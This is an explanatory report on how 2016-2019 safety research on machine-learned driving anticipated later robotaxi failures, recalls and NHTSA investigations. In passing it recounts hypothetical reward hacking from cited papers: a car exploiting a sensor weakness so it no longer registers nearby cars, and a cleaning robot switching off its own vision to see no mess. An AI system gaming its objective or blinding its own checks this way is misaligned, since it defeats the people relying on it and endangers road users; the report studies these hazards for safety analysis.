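# How well early dependability agendas anticipated the failures of deployed automated driving

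## Background on automated driving, dependability and vehicle recalls

Automated driving is the use of sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. The term covers two kinds of product, which can look alike from the outside. Driver assistance, sold in ordinary cars, steers and controls speed while a person behind the wheel watches the road and stays responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving itself within set limits. Companies use such systems mostly to run robotaxis, passenger cars for hire that usually have nobody at the wheel. Both products rely on machine learning. Engineers train a model to recognize pedestrians, for instance, by giving it a very large number of examples instead of a written description.

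Between 2016 and 2019, when robotaxis were still mostly test cars with a safety driver aboard, researchers in dependability, machine learning safety and human factors published papers on what could go wrong once software trained on data drove in traffic. We can now compare those papers with years of crashes, recalls and federal investigations. How much of what went wrong had researchers already described, and how precisely?

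Driving suits this question better than most uses of AI because the early warnings were published and dated, and the software was then deployed on public roads. Mistakes there can injure people who never agreed to take part, and a regulator with legal powers collects the reports. The case is limited because most of the accessible record is American and because driving, unlike many other tasks, has long-settled legal rules for what counts as correct.

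### From sensors to steering

An automated driving system repeats a cycle many times a second. Sensing records the surroundings with cameras and, on most robotaxis, also radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). In perception, neural networks turn the raw signals into a list of objects with positions and labels, along with lanes and traffic lights. Tracking links detections of the same object over time, such as a cyclist seen in successive frames, to calculate its speed and heading. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed that make progress, obey the rules and keep clear of everyone's predicted path. Control turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

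Each stage mostly treats the previous stage's output as correct, so early mistakes affect later stages. If perception labels a drifting plastic bag as a rock, a planner that is working correctly may still brake hard. Some newer systems, including Tesla's, use one large network trained to turn camera images into driving commands. This removes some hand-built interfaces between stages, so engineers have fewer places to check the list of detected objects for errors.

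Remote assistance is separate from the cycle. When a driverless car cannot resolve a situation, such as a police officer waving traffic down the wrong side of the road, it can send a question to remote staff. They answer it or suggest a path, but the car still steers itself.

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) summarizes. At Level 2, the car both steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3, the driver may disengage in certain conditions but must take over when prompted. Level 4 needs no human intervention inside "predefined domains", and Level 5 is not limited to such domains. In this report, "driver assistance" means Level 2. Automated driving systems begin at Level 3, and robotaxis are Level 4.

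The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for safety because it shifts responsibility for noticing problems from the driver to the driving system. Tesla uses the Model Y on both sides of this step, with driver assistance in customers' cars and an automated driving system in the company's driverless fleet.

A Level 4 car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its designers intend it to drive, such as dry freeways in daytime. If the car leaves this domain or something breaks, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is often a stop. Under the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicle Application System* (2026), an operator must itself certify that every vehicle can reach such a condition after a system failure, obeys traffic law and carries a recording device. It must also certify that the state's public safety department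 has received the operator's plan for dealing with emergency crews.

### Dependability, and why learned software strains it

Dependability is an old branch of computer engineering, with roots in aircraft, telephone exchanges and other systems whose failure has serious consequences. Its standard vocabulary dates from 2004, when Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Under this definition, a system that works only by luck is not dependable, because nobody has reason to trust it. They also give a second definition, which serves as a test. A dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It may therefore fail sometimes, and somebody has to decide how often is acceptable.

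The same paper sets out a causal chain:

fault → error → failure

A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. Faults can lie dormant for years until some input activates them. Many errors never cause a failure, because a backup catches them or the system overwrites the bad value before using it. When a component fails, its failure is a fault for any larger system that depends on it, and can lead to errors and failures there.

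Ordinary software fits the sequence of fault, error and failure well. For example, a programmer might get a sign wrong in the code that computes braking distance below minus twenty degrees. This fault has no effect until the temperature drops that low. The car then computes a distance that is too short (the error) and slides past the stop line (the failure). An engineer can find the faulty line of code, compare it with the written requirement, correct it and show that the correction works.

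Suppose a neural network misses a trailer lying on its side. The failure is that the car does not brake, and the error is that the trailer is missing from the list of objects. The fault is harder to locate. The training images may have included too few overturned trailers, the people labeling them may have followed a poor rule, or the training procedure may have penalized this miss no more than a trivial one. No line of code departs from a requirement, because nobody wrote a requirement defining a trailer in terms of pixels. Nobody can write one, which is a large part of why engineers use learning here. According to the National Academies, the accumulated methods for validating software are largely incompatible with techniques that "are not specification driven".

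In Avižienis and colleagues' scheme, service is correct when it does what the system is for, regardless of what is written in the specification. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, which exposes a fault in the specification. Such failures may be "subjective and disputable", and people may recognize them only by their consequences. They are an awkward special case in conventional software but closer to the norm in learned perception systems.

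The National Academies also note that a network that makes no mistakes on its training data may still make them on new images. It cannot be trusted on inputs unlike its training data, and existing methods are bad at identifying those inputs. Their report contrasts a 5 percent error rate, which is considered excellent on a well-known image benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards make possible for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the first rate counts mislabeled photographs and the second counts failures of whole subsystems. A car also sees the same object in many successive frames, so tracking can correct an isolated error. Tracking helps much less when the network does not recognize an object at all, since it will probably keep missing that object in later frames.

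People can still judge that a driving system has behaved wrongly, because traffic law and common sense supply a rough specification for the whole vehicle. It should stop for school buses, for example, and not hit pedestrians. But there is no such specification for the vehicle's parts, so the maker usually has to guess at the fault behind a failure that everyone can see.

A warning from 2016 should be judged partly by whether it described the mechanism of a failure, which was harder than foreseeing that some driverless car would hit something. Describing failures in advance is close to what dependability engineers call fault forecasting, one of the four standard means of achieving dependability. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults a system has, how often they will take effect and with what consequences. The agendas of 2016 to 2019 attempted much the same thing, mostly in words rather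 than numbers.

If no complete specification exists to test a system against, the usual proposal is to base trust on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument holds only while the car meets conditions like those its designers considered, so it depends heavily on the operational design domain. A domain defined as "city streets, no snow" cannot list everything that might appear on a dry city street. The National Academies call such environments "open worlds" and want a car that meets something novel to hedge by slowing down and leaving more room, which it can do only if it recognizes that the thing is novel.

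### How US regulation produces the evidence

American vehicle makers certify their own products, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mostly checks afterwards, so evidence about failures accumulates once the cars are on the road. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is an example. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla certified that the car meets every applicable federal safety standard and began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit query into the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply.

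Some of the evidence comes from crash reports that companies must file. In 2021 NHTSA issued a standing general order requiring them to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or Level 2 driver assistance, was active at the time or in the preceding 30 seconds. The reports are useful for finding events, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies because they don't include miles driven, and a manufacturer whose cars transmit data to it will learn of crashes that a rival without such data misses.

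Complaints and petitions from the public can also prompt NHTSA to investigate. A preliminary evaluation is a first look at whether a problem exists and how widespread it is, and it can begin with only a few reports. NHTSA opened one in November 2026 after five reports of magnetic chest clips breaking on child car seats. An engineering analysis examines scope and severity in more depth; the agency opened one the same day on Honda engines that fail to restart at a stop, after 701 complaints. A defect petition asks the agency to investigate, and opening a file on it commits the agency only to granting or denying the request. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), about Tesla's robotaxis, lists four reports, three of them social media posts supplied with the petition, and no crashes. An open investigation is therefore fairly weak evidence that a defect exists.

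A recall is strong evidence of a safety defect because it is the manufacturer's own formal notice that the defect exists and will be remedied. For driving software, the remedy is usually an update that doesn't require a visit to a garage. A recall covers the vehicles that run the faulty software, so a single incident can lead to the recall of an entire fleet, and the number of vehicles recalled does not measure harm. A company that promptly files recalls for small faults will also look worse on a count of recalls than one that argues with the regulator.

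A recall also does not show that the fix worked. Cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had been passing stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo finished installing a software remedy on November 17, 2025 and filed the recall on December 10. Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified in its preliminary evaluation happened after the remedy was installed. On November 6, 2026, the agency opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall had the right scope and an adequate remedy, and set out to identify what caused the later incidents. In the terms of the 2004 paper, the failure was clear, but the agency was still looking for the fault nearly a year after the fix.

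The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) separately investigates a small number of crashes in depth, states a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall or fine anyone. Its reports reconstruct what the software registered second by second and what the company's managers knew. They are usually the best source available for matching a particular crash to a particular warning, though they cover only a small fraction of the events.

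### Who operates what in December 2026

Waymo is the largest American operator. In October it had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It operates in 15 US metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

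Tesla's fleet is harder to count. Texas began publishing a register of automated vehicles on May 28, 2026, and the first tally, in Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026), was 42 vehicles for Tesla and 577 for Waymo. By November 17 the register listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 from Waymo, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. According to the same article, a registered car may not yet be carrying passengers, and the public could ride in Tesla's Cybercabs only in Austin. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reports that the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, of which riders had logged 518. The number in regular use is probably between those two figures, if the riders' log is accurate.

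Zoox, owned by Amazon, runs a boxy vehicle with inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. It had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco when NHTSA cleared it on July 30, 2026 to charge for them, subject to state and local approval (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). The exemption allows up to 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). Zoox's current fleet appears much smaller, as Quartz (2026) found 35 of its vehicles on the Texas register in May.

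The Chinese services are comparable in size to the American ones, and Pony.ai and WeRide together have roughly as many vehicles as Waymo. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Pony AI's stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide's fleet had passed 1,800 vehicles by the end of July, spread over more than 60 cities in 13 countries, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). For Apollo Go, the robotaxi arm of the search company Baidu, 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports distance instead of fleet size. Its vehicles drove about 34 million kilometers in the third quarter and more than 390 million in all, and it had a presence in 30 cities by October. NHTSA has no jurisdiction over driving in China, so an American record of failures misses a large part of the world's robotaxi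 traffic.

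## What the agendas of 2016 to 2019 warned about

The early warnings came from four groups that mostly read different journals. Safety engineers looked for places where learned software did not fit the rules car makers already followed for electronics. Machine learning researchers started from the mathematics of training. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, worried about the driver. Manufacturers and standards bodies wanted a procedure that companies could follow. "Agenda" below means any paper or report from 2016 to 2019 that lists unsolved safety problems of machine learning or automated driving.

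### Safety engineers

In most of their papers, the engineers challenged ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers list the hazards and derive requirements from them. They then follow a V-shaped process, working down from the requirements through the architecture to individual units of code, and back up with tests for each level. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues note in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that this process cannot deal with a component that works as built but fails to interpret correctly what is in front of it. It also doesn't cover misuse that the maker could have foreseen.

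*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, by Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner (April 2016), identified five reasons the V model is hard to apply to self-driving cars. Without a driver, designers can no longer count on a person to catch a mistake. The requirements are too complex to write down in full. Planning algorithms that involve randomness can react differently to the same test on two runs, so a pass is weaker evidence than it used to be. Inductive learning, in which software infers a rule from examples, may produce the wrong rule and still pass. And a driverless car has to be fail-operational, meaning that after a fault it must keep driving long enough to stop somewhere safe, whereas cruise control can switch off. Koopman and Wagner were fairly hopeful about these problems. They thought that a simpler monitor, built by conventional methods, could guard against failures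 in the parts that nobody knew how to certify.

A year later, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) asked in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* how the standard would have to change. About 40 percent of the techniques it prescribes for individual software units do not apply to a trained model. A category such as "pedestrian" is hard to specify completely, so there is no complete specification to trace the code back to. They also mentioned two hazards that had little to do with the V model. Drivers may grow complacent when automation performs well. And a car that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward may learn to increase that reward in unintended ways, for instance by exploiting a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is to other cars. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software part of the standard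 requirement by requirement and added requirements where they found gaps. They concluded that the understanding of how to use machine learning safely was "still in its infancy".

In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) sketched a safety case for a network that finds objects in camera images so that a car can avoid hitting them. The network might be required to locate people from a given distance, with a given sideways accuracy, and with no more than a given rate of misses and false detections. They left the values open because the right ones depend on speed and on what the rest of the car can do. The top claim of the safety case is that the remaining risk from the network's shortcomings is acceptable, which depends on five supporting claims being true.

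Each supporting claim is a warning turned inside out:

- The training data reflect the environment. They may not, because critical events such as a child running into the road are rare, and collecting examples of them would itself be dangerous.
- The network copes when the world drifts away from the training data. Vehicles and pedestrians change in appearance over time, and human drivers adjust their behavior once automated cars are around.
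- The network behaves consistently across similar critical situations. Adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, show that it can attach weight to the wrong features.
- The trained network still works on the car's own hardware, where image filters and buffers may differ from those used in training.
- It still works when the rest of the car changes. A different lens or mounting height can degrade it without any test catching the problem, and an update that improves average performance can spoil a situation that the old version handled safely.

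This list comes closer than the other engineering papers to naming faults that somebody could look for, though Burton did not think it would ever be complete. In November 2018 he wrote in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* that no perfect argument is possible at design time, so companies must monitor how the cars perform in the field and check whether their assumptions about the environment hold. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), several of them at the parts supplier Bosch, reported that engineers still had no consensus on how to demonstrate the performance of such networks.

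Could engineers at least measure how far a network falls short? Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed a set of scores for robustness, interpretability, completeness and correctness. Their coverage score shows the approach at its best and also where it stops. Suppose the conditions that matter are weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), road surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and direction (straight or curvy). Instead of demanding every full combination, the score counts pairs:

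3 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 21 pairs

An image of a sunny, straight stone road and an image of a rainy, curvy tarmac road each cover three different pairs out of the 21, so a data set with only these two images scores 6/21. Adding an image of a cloudy, curvy mud road raises the score to 9/21. Counting pairs instead of full combinations saves little in an example this small, but ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 full combinations and only 405 pairs. The score does not measure coverage of conditions left off the list, and a list of weather and road conditions would not include an overturned trailer.

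Other scores in the set test what a network has learned. For one, engineers cover small patches of an image in turn and record which ones most damage the detection of an object. In Cheng and colleagues' pedestrian example, if only five of the nine most sensitive positions lie on the body, the score is 5/9, and the network is partly recognizing the surroundings. When they applied the method to a real image, the network recognized a red car mostly by the correct areas, but many of the sensitive positions for a person in front of the car lay in the wrong places. They also wanted errors weighted by consequence, with the heaviest penalty for labeling a pedestrian as background. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, built this work into a toolbox with a monitor that checks, while the car drives, whether a decision resembles anything in the training data. A proprietary version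 had helped improve a Level 3 highway component at Audi, so at least one manufacturer's engineers had these warnings before the product reached customers.

By 2019 the engineering agendas had become surveys. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Rob Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson divided the work into data management, model learning, verification and deployment, and set out what each stage should achieve. Data, for example, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Their survey covers machine learning in general, and driving is one of several applications. Mohseni and colleagues, three of the four at the chipmaker NVIDIA, circulated a paper in December 2019 that dealt only with cars. They identified five gaps between the standards and machine learning: specification, transparency, verification, robustness and monitoring during operation. Monitoring is difficult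 partly because it takes so much computing power. One published method for estimating a steering network's uncertainty had to run the network 128 times for each estimate, a heavy load for a computer in a moving car.

### Machine learning researchers

The oldest of these agendas, Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, dates from January 2016 and has no cars in its examples. Its starting point is the quantity that training usually makes as small as possible:

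average loss = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here h is the model, each x is an input such as an image, each y is the right answer for it, L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and m is the number of examples. Varshney argues that a system can be dangerous even when its average loss is low. The examples may come from a different distribution from the one the system meets in use. Even if the distribution is the same, there will be few examples of rare events, and for those the model's output depends on assumptions built into its design and hardly at all on evidence. A low average is also reassuring only over a very large number of predictions, and a single bad prediction can kill. Finally, L usually measures an abstract distance between the model's answer and the right one, with no term for human harm.

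Varshney defines safety as reducing both risk, where the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty, where they are not. One remedy is the reject option, in which a model gives no answer and a person makes the decision instead. Models usually reject a case when their confidence is low. But confidence scores mean little in regions with no training examples, so a model may fail to reject the cases it has the least basis for judging.

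*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covers accidents with all kinds of machine learning systems and sorts their causes by where the designer goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective. The system may then cause negative side effects, because the objective ignores most of the world, or engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose. The designer may have the right objective but be able to check it only occasionally, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Or the learning process itself may go wrong. Safe exploration is the problem of trying things out without doing irreversible damage, and distributional shift is the problem of inputs unlike the training data.

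The running example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer, switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess, or tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Autonomous vehicles appear only as one field in which AI was advancing quickly, but the discussion of distributional shift is closely relevant to driving. Amodei and colleagues worried about silent failure, where a system performs badly while reporting that all is well. They pointed out that a safety check can fail in the same way if it also depends on a learned model, and gave the example "does my visual system believe this route is clear?" They wanted a system in an unfamiliar setting to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly.

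In 2017, *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, applied such concerns to automated driving. It traced how errors pass from perception to prediction to planning. In its main illustration, an automated car approaches an intersection while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception system detects the other car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If the perception system passes on only a single interpretation, the prediction system does not anticipate the turn, and the cars collide. If it passes on probabilities instead, the prediction system can give the turn some weight and the planner can slow the car down. The scene is hypothetical, and nobody compared the two designs on a road, but it specifies the road users, the missed cues and how the mistake leads to a crash.

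The same paper contains some less developed warnings. One is that a planner that treats other cars' future movements as fixed will struggle with merging and four-way stops, where drivers react to one another. Another is that a perception network trained separately from the rest of the system may learn to outline clouds as carefully as the vehicle ahead. McAllister and colleagues also called compliance with traffic law, including regional rules, a crucial requirement, but did not say which rules a car might break. They described research on building traffic rules into learned systems as "extremely sparse".

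### Human factors specialists

Stephen Casner, Edwin Hutchins and Don Norman published *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* in the May 2016 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. They wrote about cars that drive themselves most of the time but rely on a person to take over for the rest. Drawing on long experience with automation in aircraft cockpits, they warned that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires their help, and that their attention drifts more the better the automation performs. A driver who has to take over at short notice must first work out what is going on, and may have only a second or two to do so, while a pilot at cruising altitude usually has enough time.

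This warning conflicts with the technical papers' reliance on human intervention. When Varshney's model rejects a case, a human operator examines it. Mohseni and colleagues suggested that a car that detects an error could notify the driver to take control, but Casner, Hutchins and Norman saw that handover as the hazard. The machine learning researchers did recognize that a human might not have time to respond. Amodei and colleagues noted that asking a human may not be an option when a decision is urgent, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, wrote that on a scale of milliseconds only something like a dead man's switch will do. They did not address the driver's state of mind, although a person who has had nothing to do for an hour is a poor backup even with ten seconds' notice.

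### Companies and standards bodies

The industry documents came last and drew partly on road tests. ISO/PAS 21448, published in 2019, fills the gap that the engineers had found in ISO 26262. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise although nothing has broken: limits in what the software can do, poor awareness of the situation, confusing controls and foreseeable misuse by the driver. Under the standard, engineers sort dangerous scenarios into known and unknown ones and work on both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Mohseni and colleagues, the standard treats a machine learning component as a black box and suggests improving its performance and robustness, which they consider very hard in itself.

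Eleven companies, including BMW, Daimler, Intel and Baidu, published *Safety First for Automated Driving* in July 2019. They organized it around principles such as staying within the operational design domain, handing over control safely, recording data and reaching a minimal risk condition. UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories released as a draft the same year, calls for the developer of a driverless vehicle to produce a safety case, and lists many hazards that the case should address. The breadth of both documents makes them useful checklists but weak evidence of foresight, since a list of hundreds of hazards will contain most of what later happens.

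### Where the groups agreed

The table lists twelve warnings and who made them. "In passing" means a remark of a few lines. A dash means the warning was not a leading topic for anyone in that column. The dashes are less certain for the long industry documents than for the short papers.

| Warning | Safety engineering | Machine learning safety | Human factors | Industry and standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
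| A model makes confident mistakes on inputs unlike its training data | Burton and colleagues; Ashmore; Mohseni and colleagues | Varshney; Amodei and colleagues; McAllister and colleagues | – | ISO/PAS 21448 |
| Rare but dangerous situations are absent from training and test data | Burton and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | Varshney | – | ISO/PAS 21448 |
| Nobody can fully specify what perception must recognize | Koopman and Wagner; Salay and colleagues; Mohseni and colleagues | – | – | – |
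| A confidence score does not reveal the model's mistakes | Mohseni and colleagues | Varshney; Amodei and colleagues | – | – |
| Perception errors mislead prediction and planning | Burton and colleagues, in passing | McAllister and colleagues | – | – |
| Conventional testing cannot establish safety by itself | Koopman and Wagner; Burton and colleagues | – | – | UL 4600 draft |
| New cameras, hardware or software versions degrade a trained model | Burton and colleagues; Ashmore | – | – | UL 4600 draft |
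| A badly chosen objective leads to side effects or reward hacking | Salay and colleagues, in passing | Amodei and colleagues | – | – |
| A system does damage while learning by trial and error | Burton and colleagues, in passing | Amodei and colleagues | – | – |
| Tiny deliberate changes to an image fool the network | Burton and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues, in passing | – | *Safety First*, under security |
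| Drivers stop watching and cannot take over in time | Salay and colleagues, in passing | – | Casner, Hutchins and Norman | ISO/PAS 21448; *Safety First* |
| With no driver as backup, the car must stay safe after a fault | Koopman and Wagner | Varshney and Alemzadeh | – | *Safety First* |

The technical groups agreed most about unfamiliar inputs. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests, because the authors had read one another. Burton and colleagues cite Varshney, McAllister and colleagues cite Amodei and colleagues, and Mohseni and colleagues cite all of these and Salay and colleagues. Several entries in the top row therefore repeat an idea from 2016 and add detail about cars. Most of these papers did not go as far as the related point, known as the heavy tail, that many different rare situations may together carry much of the risk.

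Some warnings came largely from one group. Only the engineers emphasized changing hardware and new software versions, probably because car makers build the same function into many models and revise it for years. Reward hacking, side effects and unsafe exploration were mainly concerns of the machine learning researchers, who were thinking of systems that learn by acting. These hazards were less relevant to most driving software of the period, which learned from labeled recordings before it went on the road. Only one group studied driver inattention in depth, even though driver assistance was the only kind of driving automation that ordinary customers could already buy.

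### How to grade a warning

Everything that goes wrong with a driverless car resembles some earlier warning if the warning is vague enough. To compare the agendas with the record, we need to ask how specific each one was about a given kind of failure. The foresight grade has four steps:

- 0: the text does not mention the problem.
- 1: it names the category, such as "perception errors" or "unexpected changes in the environment".
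- 2: it describes the mechanism, so that a reader learns why the failure would happen.
- 3: it describes a concrete scenario on the road, specific enough for an engineer to build a test from it.

A scenario about a cleaning robot does not score a 3 for driving, however vivid it is. Each score comes with a note on whether the warning was central to the text or made in passing, because an author who devotes a whole paper to one hazard has committed more to that warning than one who lists it among fifty.

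To count as foresight of a mechanism, a text must also have appeared before the first case became public. Two fatal crashes during the period disqualify a good deal of work. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla with its driver assistance engaged hit the side of a truck's trailer that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Cheng and colleagues proposed their heavy penalty for missed pedestrians in June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, so they get no credit for foreseeing that kind of failure. The rule can be unfair to researchers who had an idea years before they published it, but it prevents descriptions of past crashes from being counted as predictions.

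The grades are this report's own judgement. Another reader could reasonably move many of them up or down a step.

The warning about inputs unlike the training data is relevant to the Florida crash. According to McAllister and colleagues, perception confused the white side of the trailer with the bright sky, and the mistake passed on to motion planning. Varshney had described the general mechanism in January 2016, writing that where examples are sparse, a model's output rests on built-in assumptions and its confidence is no guide. This was central to the paper, but the paper included no road scene, so it gets a 2. Amodei and colleagues posted their agenda on June 21, 2016, six weeks after the crash but nine days before Tesla and NHTSA made it public, so it narrowly passes the date rule. Distributional shift was one of their five problems, and they explained how it leads to silent errors, but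 their examples are set in offices and factories, so they also get a 2.

Varshney and Alemzadeh, writing in October 2016, mention the truck's height, its white color and the bright sky. Their wording alone would earn a 3, but the date rule reduces it to 0 because they were describing a crash that had already been in the news. They also wrongly reported that the truck driver died. McAllister and colleagues also lose credit for the trailer under this rule, but their intersection scene can still be graded for a different mechanism. The warning's best grade for this crash is therefore 2, and the warning is central to both texts.

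Even that may be generous. Nobody outside the companies knows what the training data contained. Mobileye, which supplied the camera system, said in 2016 that its technology was not yet designed to brake for vehicles crossing the car's path. If so, the crash had more to do with a missing function than with unfamiliar data. The relevant warning would then be about incomplete requirements. Koopman and Wagner had named that category in April 2016 but had not described anything like a crossing truck, so the warning scores a 1.

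## Unfamiliar objects, floods and closed roads

The technical groups' most widely shared warning was that engineers cannot collect training data or write requirements for every situation a car will meet. Since late 2022, Waymo's cars have driven into chains, a utility pole, flood water and closed freeway lanes, and the company has had to account for all of these in recall filings. The filings are short and guarded, but in some of them Waymo described what its software had registered before the car failed, so those cases can be compared with the earlier warnings.

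### What data and requirements leave out

The data problem is distributional shift, and it doesn't take a new kind of situation to cause it. A change in how often familiar situations occur is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perception model makes a mistake in 0.1% of ordinary scenes and in 20% of scenes with roadworks. If one test scene in a thousand contains roadworks, the overall error rate looks excellent:

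0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 20% ≈ 0.12%

Now the company extends its service to roads where one scene in fifty contains roadworks:

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 0.50%

The model's error rate has roughly quadrupled, although nobody has changed the model. The first error rate was accurate only for the roads where the testers collected their scenes.

This is the milder version of the problem, because an engineer could have found the 20% by breaking the test results down by type of scene. If a type of scene is missing from the data altogether, the test results give no figure for it, and as Varshney pointed out in 2016, the model's own confidence is no guide there. Robotaxi companies also cause much of the shift themselves, because they choose when to add a new city, season or class of road, and each addition changes the mix of situations.

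Requirements pose a different problem, which Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki illustrated in 2017 with the category "pedestrian". An engineer can start by defining a pedestrian as a person on foot, but must then decide whether to include someone in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter, a worker standing waist-deep in a manhole or a shop mannequin on a cart. Each decision leaves further cases open.

"Closed lane" is arguably harder to define than "pedestrian", because a pedestrian is a physical object, while a lane is closed because somebody with authority closed it. That person may signal this with cones, a raised hand, a sign at the ramp or a truck carrying a lit arrow. The road surface behind the cones can still look drivable.

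### The heavy tail

Koopman and Wagner set out the testing problem in 2016. The usual way to improve a self-driving car is to drive it until something goes wrong, fix that, and carry on driving. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argued that this routine could stall well short of acceptable safety if the risk on the road has a heavy tail, meaning that much of it is spread over many rare situations.

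Simple arithmetic shows why. Imagine two worlds that produce surprises at the same overall rate:

10 kinds × 1 per 10 million miles = 1 surprise per million miles

100,000 kinds × 1 per 100 billion miles = 1 surprise per million miles

Fixing one kind removes 10% of the surprises in the world with ten kinds. In the world with 100,000 kinds it removes 0.001%.

Suppose two environments each produce about one surprise per million miles, but the first has ten equally likely kinds of surprise and the second has 100,000. A fleet that drives 100 million miles in either will meet about 100 surprises. In the first, each kind turns up about ten times, so the engineers have almost certainly seen them all, and the surprises stop if their fixes work. In the second, nearly all 100 surprises are different, and fixing every one perfectly lowers the rate only to 0.999 per million miles. An observer can tell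 the two environments apart by checking whether surprises repeat, but not from the overall rate alone.

One reply is that a fix for one kind of surprise also helps with others. A model that has learned to avoid a mattress on the road will probably do better with a sofa, and a lidar reading of something solid ahead is a reason to brake, whatever the object is. If a typical fix covered 10,000 kinds of surprise, ten fixes would be enough for the world with 100,000. The argument therefore depends on how far fixes generalize, which is an empirical question. Koopman proposes an approach that doesn't depend on fixes generalizing, in which the car detects that it is facing a surprise and stays safe without knowing what the surprise is.

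### Chains, a pole and flood water

In May 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo based on 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes and none with an injury. The incidents included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2024). Investigators had also found public reports of Waymo cars entering construction zones, two years before the company's first recall for that reason.

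Ten days after opening the file, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last on December 11, 2024. Nobody was hurt. The resulting recall covers 1,212 vehicles and is described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). In the report, Waymo attributed the collisions to the way its software detected the barrier "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", but did not say which applied to which crash. The company also wrote that it had identified such barriers as an area for improvement through its own safety process before NHTSA asked, and that software it installed across the fleet between November 7 and December 26, 2024 made these collisions much less likely.

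A chain across a driveway is plausibly hard for an automated car to detect, since it is thin, fills few pixels and rarely blocks a road that cars use. Still, the problem recurred, and Waymo's vehicles hit chains, gates and similar barriers sixteen times in about two years. Driving, failing and fixing is the right routine for surprises that recur, and Waymo says it worked here.

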